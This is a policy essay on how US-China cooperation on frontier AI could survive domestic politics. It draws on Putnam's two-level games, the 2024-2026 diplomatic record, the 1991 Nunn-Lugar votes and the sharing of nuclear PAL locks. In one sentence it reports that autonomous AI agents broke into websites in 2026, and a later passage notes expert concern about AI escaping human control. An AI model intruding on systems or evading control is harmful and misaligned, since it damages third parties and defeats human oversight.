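# Making AI cooperation with a rival state politically survivable: framing, sequencing and safeguards

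## What a cooperation deal has to survive at home

States that compete over a strategic technology sometimes also cooperate on it. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a crisis hotline in 1963 and flew a joint space mission in 1975, while each had nuclear missiles aimed at the other. Since 2024 the United States and China have held official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence. A government that enters such an arrangement usually faces the charge at home that it is giving the technology away. The charge carries particular weight for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), because one model may serve commerce, science, espionage and war, and because American politicians of both parties say the country must keep its lead over China.

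A deal is politically survivable when a government can announce it, authorise it, fund it and keep it through a change of government, despite domestic opposition. Some bad deals meet this test. Five tactics for making a deal survivable recur in the history of such deals: presenting the joint work as safety only, moving by reciprocal steps that either side can undo, verifying the rival's conduct before handing anything over, winning support from legislators in both parties, and acting soon after a crisis. Most of the evidence is American, because Congress argues in public and the Chinese leadership does not.

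### The four hurdles

A deal first has to survive being announced. The leader has to say openly that the government is working with the rival, and opponents can attack that fact without ever reading the terms. Nobody holds a formal veto at this point, but the leader may decide the political damage would be too great, or cabinet colleagues may brief against the idea until it is dropped. Members of Congress and the press can add to the damage. Governments often get through this stage by saying very little, but then the deal has no public text for anyone to defend later.

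The second hurdle is legal authority, and in American law the requirements depend on the form of the deal. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. A deal that Congress approves by statute needs a majority in each chamber and, in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate. The president can conclude an executive agreement on his own authority without a vote, and presidents have used that form for crisis hotlines. But under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the president needs a treaty or a new law to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner." It is unsettled whether a limit on a general-purpose AI model would count as a limit on armaments.

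Private companies build frontier AI, so a government can promise a rival only what it can make those companies do, a difficulty that nuclear negotiators did not have. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how limited that power is in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it issues no licenses and works through voluntary agreements with developers. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Export law, however, is already binding. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, and in 2026 the administration invoked the export regulations to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made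 by the American developer Anthropic. The Commerce Department could therefore stop some kinds of technical exchange without a vote in Congress.

A still smaller group can block a deal by denying it money. The appropriations committees of the House and Senate write the annual spending acts, and one sentence in such an act can end a programme. Since 2011 Congress has used one such clause, the Wolf Amendment, to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending on bilateral work with China. The exceptions are work that Congress has specifically authorised and work that the agency certifies in advance, after consulting the FBI, as carrying no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The White House office helps write American AI policy, so the clause already affects this field. Existing budgets can cover a telephone line and a few staff, but a joint laboratory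 would need new funding.

Finally, a deal has to survive a change of government. A new president can drop an executive agreement on the first day in office, and Donald Trump dropped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Ratification makes leaving harder but does not prevent it. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the United States left it in 2019. Small channels can also lapse without any decision when the officials who ran them leave. According to Asia Society, a change of government has already ended one US-China AI channel, which opened in Geneva in 2024, along with the State Department post that helped to run it. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the channel and no institution with technical capacity or authority over frontier models had a stake in it. That is plausible, but it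 rests on one case, and an incoming president who wanted to discard his predecessor's AI policy might have let a better-staffed channel lapse as well.

China's leaders face no election and no independent legislature. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties but in practice does not refuse what the Party leadership has agreed. The weakness outsiders can see is bureaucratic. Several ministries, the security services and the military share responsibility for AI policy, and Asia Society finds no body with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Beijing may therefore make a promise that is politically safe at home but that no agency is able to carry out.

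### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He argued that a negotiator bargains at two tables at once, one with the foreign government and one with the legislators, agencies, firms and voters at home who must accept the result. Putnam called all the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal between the United States and China can hold only if it lies in both countries' win-sets, and the smaller either set is, the less likely they are to overlap. A small win-set can still help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing more. A state may also break a deal its leader meant to keep because the domestic table refuses it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and a rival who expects it will offer less at the start. Each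 of the five tactics is an attempt to widen the win-set at home, but each may narrow the rival's. For example, Beijing may not allow inspections strict enough to satisfy senators.

### Four degrees of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" covers arrangements that have almost nothing in common politically, so it helps to separate four degrees.

Incident warnings are the least demanding form of cooperation. One government tells the other that an AI system has done, or may be about to do, something dangerous across the border, and neither has to share anything about how models are built. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, that both governments would first need rules obliging their own companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for passing a report on, and probably technical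 staff for the job. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country, as agents built on OpenAI models did in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on cases that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as a hospital knocked offline by a cyberattack that an AI system launched by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks, and would send anything involving nuclear command systems quickly to the two leaders.

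At the second degree, the two governments tell each other how they test models for safety before release, which dangers they test for, and what results would make them hold a model back. Asia Society suggests that the misuse of AI for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither government wants third parties to acquire such capabilities. However, the best American knowledge on this subject is classified. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in a Top Secret environment. Cybersecurity is even more awkward. Asia Society also lists it among the first candidates for confidence-building, because both sides recognise the risk, but calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

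In joint research, the third degree, scientists from both countries work on the same problem and share results and perhaps code. They also pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. In pooled development, the fourth degree, the two states would build a frontier system together and share its chips, designs and control. Under one reading of current American law, the four degrees fare roughly as follows against the first three hurdles.

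| Degree | What an opponent can say | Legal route in the United States | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | We are telling the rival where our systems fail | Executive agreement | A small staff, within existing budgets |
| Exchange of safety and testing practice | We are teaching the rival to build better models | Executive agreement, inside export-control and secrecy law | Staff time at the testing bodies |
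| Joint research | Our scientists are training theirs | Export licences, and probably a statute for anything large | A line in each year's spending acts |
| Pooled development | We are handing over the lead | Treaty or statute | Large appropriations over many years |

The fourth hurdle is hardest for the lowest degree of cooperation, which is the easiest to start but also the easiest to lose, because a line with a handful of staff has no statute behind it and no member of Congress whose district depends on it.

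### The official record, May 2024 to November 2026

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it at a summit in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint text. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement is not legally binding and includes no way to check compliance, but as of mid-2026 it was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries that Asia Society could name.

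The two leaders took up the subject again during Trump's state visit to Beijing, which Fudan University (2026) dates to 13 to 15 May 2026 and credits with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The two governments reported the visit differently. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answering a question at a press briefing, said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

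Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade talks with China, had openly discussed AI guardrails on American television that same month. He presented the discussions as a sign of American strength, saying he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The American fact sheet left them out, which Asia Society reads as a sign that the agencies were not ready. The White House may instead have wanted to advertise only gains, and the public record does not show which explanation is right.

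Talks between officials followed in September, as an add-on to a trade meeting. In July Reuters had reported plans for them, the first AI dialogue under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September in New York, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on economic questions, and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives no further detail about the AI talks.

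Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the firmest written commitments so far. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (the SI Dialogue) "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and said the two countries had agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement and explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake to him. China's own list of eight outcomes, reported in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), matches the American text on the dialogue, the November date and the incident channel, but keeps the word AI. Each text has only a few sentences on the subject. Neither government explained which incidents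 would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other, a gap that Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the next morning in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The leaders' public remarks around the summit were narrower. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Putnam's terms, he was publicly defining an American win-set that included warnings and talks, with joint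 research and pooled development well outside it. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The September announcements had promised only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent went further on 10 November, in a speech to the non-profit National Committee on US-China Relations. He said that Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which belongs to the second degree. He also said that the two governments were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. The plan to compare testing methods rests on this one speech by a cabinet member. The fullest quotations from it are in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state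 outlet Sputnik, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the same aims and adds that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to map out an action plan for a stable overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The main AI result became public only the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying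 first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second promise is narrower and leaves out most of what armies do with AI.

VOA reported that this understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. Yet on the same day in Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they still have to settle which operations count as major. The Lima statement of 2024 was far narrower,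 covering only nuclear weapons, but both governments have it in writing, so a later official can hold the other side to it.

Also on 20 November, Trump told the press that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The public record up to 25 November does not show that the SI Dialogue held its November session. The September texts promised a further round that month, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance it. Yet neither he nor Trump described a meeting of delegations when they came home, and VOA, writing the week after, mentions none. The Korea Times had taken the phrase "next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting, and on that loose reading the promise was kept on 19 November. By contrast, the US-China Board of Trade, which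 the leaders set up in the same series of summits, held the first meeting of its agriculture working group in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it the following day, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. AI officials may have met without publicity, since both governments have reasons to keep such a session quiet. If they did, the dialogue has yet to face public scrutiny at home.

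## Presenting joint work as safety only

The Trump administration has mostly presented its AI talks with China to Americans as a safety measure. Semafor reported that in May 2026 Bessent told CNBC the two governments would work out best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". By September the main subject was warnings about accidents. Both are examples of safety-only framing, in which a government presents cooperation as reducing shared dangers and promises not to share anything that would make the rival's systems more powerful.

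The political argument for this frame is that voters and legislators object to strengthening the rival, safety work does not strengthen it, and so they will tolerate safety work. The claim that safety work does not strengthen the rival is a technical one, and even advocates of cooperation have doubts about it. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge Trump to strike an AI deal with Beijing but concede that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined" in practice. The politics depends on whether strengthening the rival is what people actually object to, and whether they would accept the work if convinced that it did not do so.

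### What voters object to

American Compass, a conservative think tank, found in a survey that most Americans were sceptical of handing technology to China. Yet even the respondents it classed as China Hawks preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55% to 24%. "Cooperation" apparently puts people off less than "sharing technology" does, although the questions also differed in substance.

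Most voters also do not think the lead over China must be protected whatever the consequences. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers who feel threatened by AI, so that result deserves somewhat less weight. Both polls were about rules for American companies, and voters who would accept a slower American industry for the sake of safety may still refuse to help a Chinese one.

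The closest thing to a controlled test is a survey experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which appears to come from the same survey of 2,000 Americans as *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The researchers told everyone that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some respondents one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk in warning that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but added Stephen Hawking's comments on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated two statements, one favouring more spending on military AI even if it worsened the race, and the other favouring working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

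On average, people weakly agreed with both military spending and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). The articles changed views little, except for the Musk article, which lowered agreement with military spending by 27% but did not noticeably raise support for cooperation.

Respondents leaned towards cooperation even after reading that the United States would lose advantages through it, which counts somewhat against the safety-only argument. However, the researchers varied the case for cooperation and kept the description of it fixed. That description combined joint work by American and Chinese laboratories with common safety standards, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people would accept the standards and refuse the laboratories. Another survey question, about how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems,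 offers a small hint. Respondents gave the highest average, 48%, to value alignment (making AI systems act on human values) and the lowest, 40%, to preventing intrusive surveillance. But the survey predates ChatGPT and the present rivalry over frontier models.

No published experiment seems to have described the same joint AI project to some respondents as safety work and to others as joint research, so any figure for the effect of the framing itself is a guess.

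### The Soviet aid votes of 1991

The usual evidence that the frame works on legislators is two decisions that Congress took within a fortnight. In August 1991, hardliners tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Later that month, Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed spending part of the American defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. He called it "defense by different means", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected that it would break a budget agreement. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a raid on the defence budget and pointed out that the Soviets still had a huge nuclear arsenal.

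By early November Aspin and his Senate counterpart, Sam Nunn, had a plan for up to $1 billion, which they had negotiated secretly with Cheney and two White House officials. They added it to the annual defence bill just as negotiators from the two chambers were finishing the text. The money would pay for distributing food and medicine and for converting the Soviet military to civilian work, including retraining officers and weapons scientists. Dole's press secretary described this as "a golden parachute for Communist airmen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991). Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, said the plan would be extremely difficult to defend when thousands of defence workers in his state had lost their jobs.

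The timing was bad because the country was in recession, Democrats were accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting it, and Harris Wofford had just won an upset in a Pennsylvania Senate race by stressing domestic needs. Bush's officials would say only that they had "no objection" to the aid. Nunn withdrew the plan on 13 November, which was an embarrassing defeat. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* attributed it to bipartisan opposition and the administration's indifference.

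Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 for an amendment by Nunn and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. It allowed the president to spend up to $500 million of the defence budget on destroying and securing Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons. Dodd and Wofford voted for it, and Dole co-sponsored it.

The sponsors worked hard to distinguish their proposal from foreign aid, as the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows. Lugar told his colleagues that it was "not foreign aid", Nunn called it self-defence, and Joe Biden, then a senator, said that "assistance" was a misnomer. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said that he had mostly voted against foreign aid for many years and probably would again, and that he wanted his constituents in West Virginia to understand that this was different.

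Much besides the label changed in the twelve days between the defeat and the landslide, so the new label alone may not explain the reversal. Aspin had been using the security argument since August, and Nunn had defended the $1 billion plan partly on the ground that it would reduce Soviet weapons.

| | Plan that Nunn withdrew on 13 November | Amendment that passed on 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $1 billion | $500 million |
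| Uses | Food, medicine, military conversion, retraining of officers and scientists | Destroying, moving, storing and safeguarding weapons |
| Drafting | Two chairmen and three officials, in secret | About 20 senators from both parties |
| Vehicle | The $291 billion defence bill, at the last minute | A treaty-implementation bill, after open debate |
| White House | "No objection" | No opposition, but no clear endorsement before the vote |
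| Dole | Opposed | Co-sponsor |

The change in content was real. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, explained his support by listing what the sponsors had removed, namely the retraining of soldiers and workers and the humanitarian aid. They had also added six conditions. Before any money moved, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to:

- investing substantially in the destruction of its own weapons;
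- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs;
- not reusing material from destroyed warheads in new ones;
- helping the United States to verify the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights.

Nunn credited Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative members of the Senate, with the condition on verification.

Yet food aid returned hours after the first vote, when senators voted 87 to 7 to spend another $200 million on flying food, medicine and other supplies to Soviet cities, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported. David Boren, who sponsored the airlift, presented it as national security too, arguing that hunger could bring down the leaders who had agreed to dismantle the weapons. Senators evidently would pay for more than securing warheads if they could describe it as protecting Americans.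 That justification did not extend to converting the Soviet military to civilian work, and neither measure restored the money for that or for retraining officers. House and Senate negotiators then cut the total further, settling on $400 million for securing and dismantling weapons and $100 million for the airlift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*.

The White House's position is less clear. The newspaper wrote that it supported the new version, but Nunn said on the Senate floor that he had heard neither opposition nor affirmative support, and Dole was also unsure of the administration's position. If they were right, the White House was barely more supportive when the second plan passed than it had been when its lukewarm backing helped to sink the first.

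Meanwhile, Soviet nuclear officials had come to Washington to ask for help, intelligence agencies were warning the Senate about disorder in the Soviet Union, and Ukraine was about to vote on independence. Dole and Al Gore also agreed in the debate that nobody should make partisan attacks on Bush for spending the money, which removed much of the risk for both parties.

The security label probably helped, but only once the contents matched it. It gave Byrd a way to defend the aid in West Virginia, but it would have been unconvincing on a scheme to retrain Soviet officers. Aid could also pass without the label. In July 1992 the Senate voted 76 to 20 for an openly economic package, with $12 billion for the International Monetary Fund and $1 billion in direct aid to the former Soviet republics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Passes Aid Package for Ex-Soviet States*. That was ten fewer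 votes in favour than the security-labelled aid received, but the Soviet Union had dissolved by then and senators knew that Bush would sign the bill, so the gap does not measure the label's effect.

Using 1991 as the model has a further problem. The loudest and most damaging objection then was that the money should be spent at home. Nunn acknowledged that some critics also accused him of helping a potential adversary, but that charge was hard to press while the Soviet Union was collapsing. An incident line costs almost nothing, so the objection about money hardly applies to it. The main objection now is that cooperation helps a rival, because China's AI industry is growing and close behind the American one.

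### The science agreement of 2024

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement is a closer precedent, because the rival is the same and the worry was about technology. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979. It sets the terms for research cooperation between the two countries' government agencies but does not fund any research. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and on 13 December the two governments signed a protocol amending it and extending it for five years.

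The State Department defended the renewal by pointing to how much it had narrowed the agreement. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the American government defines to include AI and semiconductors. It also strengthens the terms on the security of researchers and on China's duty to share data in return. House Republicans, including John Moolenaar, chair of the committee on competition with China, had asked the administration to leave the decision to Trump. They had no vote on the renewal because it was an executive agreement.

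The label "basic research" played roughly the same role in this agreement that "safety" is meant to play in AI cooperation. Basic research can also strengthen a rival, but scientists usually publish it, so opponents find it harder to describe the results as secrets given away. The label was also accurate, because the negotiators had narrowed the text to fit it. The precedent is still discouraging for frontier AI, because the government made the agreement defensible partly by excluding AI, and the narrowing did not win over the House critics.

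Contacts on AI governance have continued outside the agreement. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for frontier models. It distinguishes such contacts from cooperation between the two governments. The contacts are too small to attract much of an attack, so their survival is weak evidence of whether a safety-only frame protects joint work.

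### Incidents in, chips out

At the New York talks of 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else.

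Excluding chips from the safety talks helps politically at home. Chips are the clearest example of something that would make Chinese AI more powerful, so leaving them out makes it harder for an opponent to describe the talks as a covert way to loosen controls. The exclusion also stops American negotiators from trading chips for a warning system.

But the same administration was also allowing chip sales to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none of them by late May. The January 2026 regulations give the American government part of the revenue from such sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the distinction by saying that the United States would keep its cutting-edge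 advantages, and that it would be "dumb" to sell those to a country able to copy them and leap ahead.

So even officials who repeat the objection to strengthening the rival make exceptions to it. The administration was prepared to sell computing power to Chinese AI companies when it could point to American revenue. Similarly, in 1991 senators funded food for the Soviet Union after hearing how it would protect Americans. A visible gain for the United States may persuade legislators as effectively as a promise that the rival gets nothing, and it is easier to prove.

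The talks have also drifted beyond safety. The two governments' September texts, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover "risks and benefits", not just safety. Besides the comparison of testing methods, Bessent's November speech promised an exchange of best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Sputnik quoted it. In six months, "safety" has covered keeping models from terrorists, warning each other of accidents and comparing test methods. These activities pass very different amounts of know-how to the other side, so using one word for all of them invites people to ask what it will cover next.

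Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to discuss a different subject, the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. The idea has some expert support. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found experts in both countries worried about AI systems that escape human control. But this risk is politically harder to discuss than terrorism, where the danger comes from third parties whom nobody defends. Each government would have to admit that its own companies might build something they cannot manage.

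### Theft and naivety

Opponents can reject the safety frame without opposing safety. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that they would probably involve the theft of intellectual property and that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Semafor judged that the debate did not follow party lines, though three senators are weak evidence for that.

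The "safety only" frame is a weak answer to Blumenthal's charge of theft, because the charge concerns the contact itself rather than the subject of the meeting. A Chinese engineer could attend a sincere discussion of safety testing and still leave knowing more about how American models work. Recent events could also feed this fear. Fudan University's analysts describe a White House memorandum from before the Beijing summit, which accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a developer copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic also refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report that Semafor mentions. Limits on who attends the talks and what they may see would address these concerns better than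 the "safety only" label, which does nothing about them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo similarly says that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The charge of naivety is that Beijing will talk about shared dangers for as long as talking is useful and then do as it likes. This charge is less specific and probably more effective on television. American officials are more vulnerable to it the more earnestly they speak about common humanity, which may be why Bessent preferred to say that China was talking only because the United States was ahead. That remark protects him in Washington, but it can also reach Chinese officials.

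### The frame in Beijing

Beijing has tied safety to chips and market access from the start. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Its account of the May 2024 Geneva meeting includes its protest against American restrictions on its AI sector. To Beijing, an American offer to discuss safety while keeping the chip controls can look like a way to manage China's rise rather than a shared danger.

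Chinese scholars who write in English for foreign readers put it more mildly. Fudan University's analysts rather like Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors, which they call "a mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat" because it turns attention away from direct military competition between the two states. They are warier of his promise to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and roll them out to the world, which they read as an ambition to compete over norms. They also regard the chip issue as the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue.

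An essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that "excessive securitisation" could draw AI governance entirely into geopolitical confrontation, and a second Tsinghua University piece says that two American directives of June 2026 place AI safety firmly within a national security framework. Both pieces support cooperation, and neither calls safety a cover for containment, but both express concern that Washington will define safety by itself.

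This leaves American officials in the kind of bind Putnam described. Excluding chips makes the talks easier to defend in Congress, but Beijing sees it as evidence that the Americans are not serious. Bessent's language about strength and American values has the same two effects. China has so far agreed to the dialogue and the channel anyway, so its suspicion has not stopped arrangements that require little of it. That suspicion would matter more if Washington asked for a larger concession, such as access to Chinese test results.

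### When the label hides something

Some people who favour cooperation also object to the frame. If officials call a programme safety work and it also passes useful know-how to the rival, they have misled voters, and the programme will be in trouble as soon as a journalist or a congressional committee finds out. The objection is sound when officials use the label to hide the transfer, and the 1991 case suggests how a government can avoid doing so.

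Nunn and Aspin gained nothing by drafting their plan in secret, because colleagues who learned of it at the last minute felt no duty to defend it. The text of the November amendment, by contrast, limited the programme to destroying weapons, to moving, storing and safeguarding them for that purpose, and to setting up safeguards against their spread. The president had to notify Congress of planned spending at least 15 days before committing any money, and to report on the work every quarter, so a sceptical senator could check whether the money was going to the stated purposes.

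In the years after 1991, the Nunn-Lugar programme also paid for housing for demobilised officers and for converting arms factories, neither of which was closely related to securing warheads. In 1996 Congress barred it from spending on housing and job retraining. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the whole programme as wasteful and dangerous, though it granted that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the emergency effort in 1991. Critics had identified activities that did not fit the safety label, and Congress could cut those while the work on weapons continued.

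The sponsors' claim was also hard to expose as false, because they never said that the Soviets would get nothing. Moscow was to receive money, equipment and expert help, and Biden argued that Americans would gain more: "We are not assisting the Soviet Union. We are assisting ourselves." Supporters of AI cooperation could make a comparable case by admitting that telling China how American laboratories test for biological-weapons risk might help Chinese developers somewhat, and arguing that the help is worth giving because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans too. This is a weaker slogan than "safety only" and might lose votes at the start, but it leaves much less for an opponent to uncover later.

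Officials who want to keep the stronger slogan can at least publish what they will not share. Greer did so for chips in September. By late November, neither government had published a similar limit for the exchange on testing, which a critic would examine first.

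## Whether safety help can be kept apart from capability

The label "safety only" is accurate only if some knowledge would make a Chinese model less dangerous without also making it more powerful. Capability spillover is any gain in power that safety work produces as a side effect. American officials have had to judge the size of such spillover before, first with locks on nuclear weapons and later with rockets, and we know what they decided and how Congress reacted.

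### A lock that could be explained in a speech

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well as its own, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Moscow's orders.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four American decisions about sharing this kind of technology. In 1962 and 1963, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, Americans told the Soviets about early PALs through a public speech, a meeting in Chicago and a conference of Pugwash, an international network of scientists who meet across political divides. In the 1990s the United States withheld advanced PALs from China, and it later withheld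 them from Pakistan. Yet between 1994 and 2007 it shared with Russia complex methods for keeping warheads safe.

Ding argues that a simple concept can be shared by describing it, while sharing a complex device takes tacit knowledge and trust. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock on a warhead was practical, they could design one to suit their own weapons, and the Americans had revealed almost nothing about theirs. A modern PAL sits deep inside the warhead, so explaining it properly also reveals something about the warhead. The owner has to send people who can answer questions and correct mistakes, perhaps for years, and those people know other secrets. Neither side will accept that without some confidence that the other is not just spying.

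RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this to AI. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share PALs with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances favoured it. It therefore wants American specialists to get to know their Chinese counterparts now, before there is anything sensitive to discuss.

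The Pakistani case also shows that a lock is not always a pure gain in safety, even though it doesn't make a weapon more powerful. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall risk.

### What China asked for

China wanted help with PALs well before the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a 1982 visit to Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Agnew went as a private citizen and brought back a Chinese request for help with PALs. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted.

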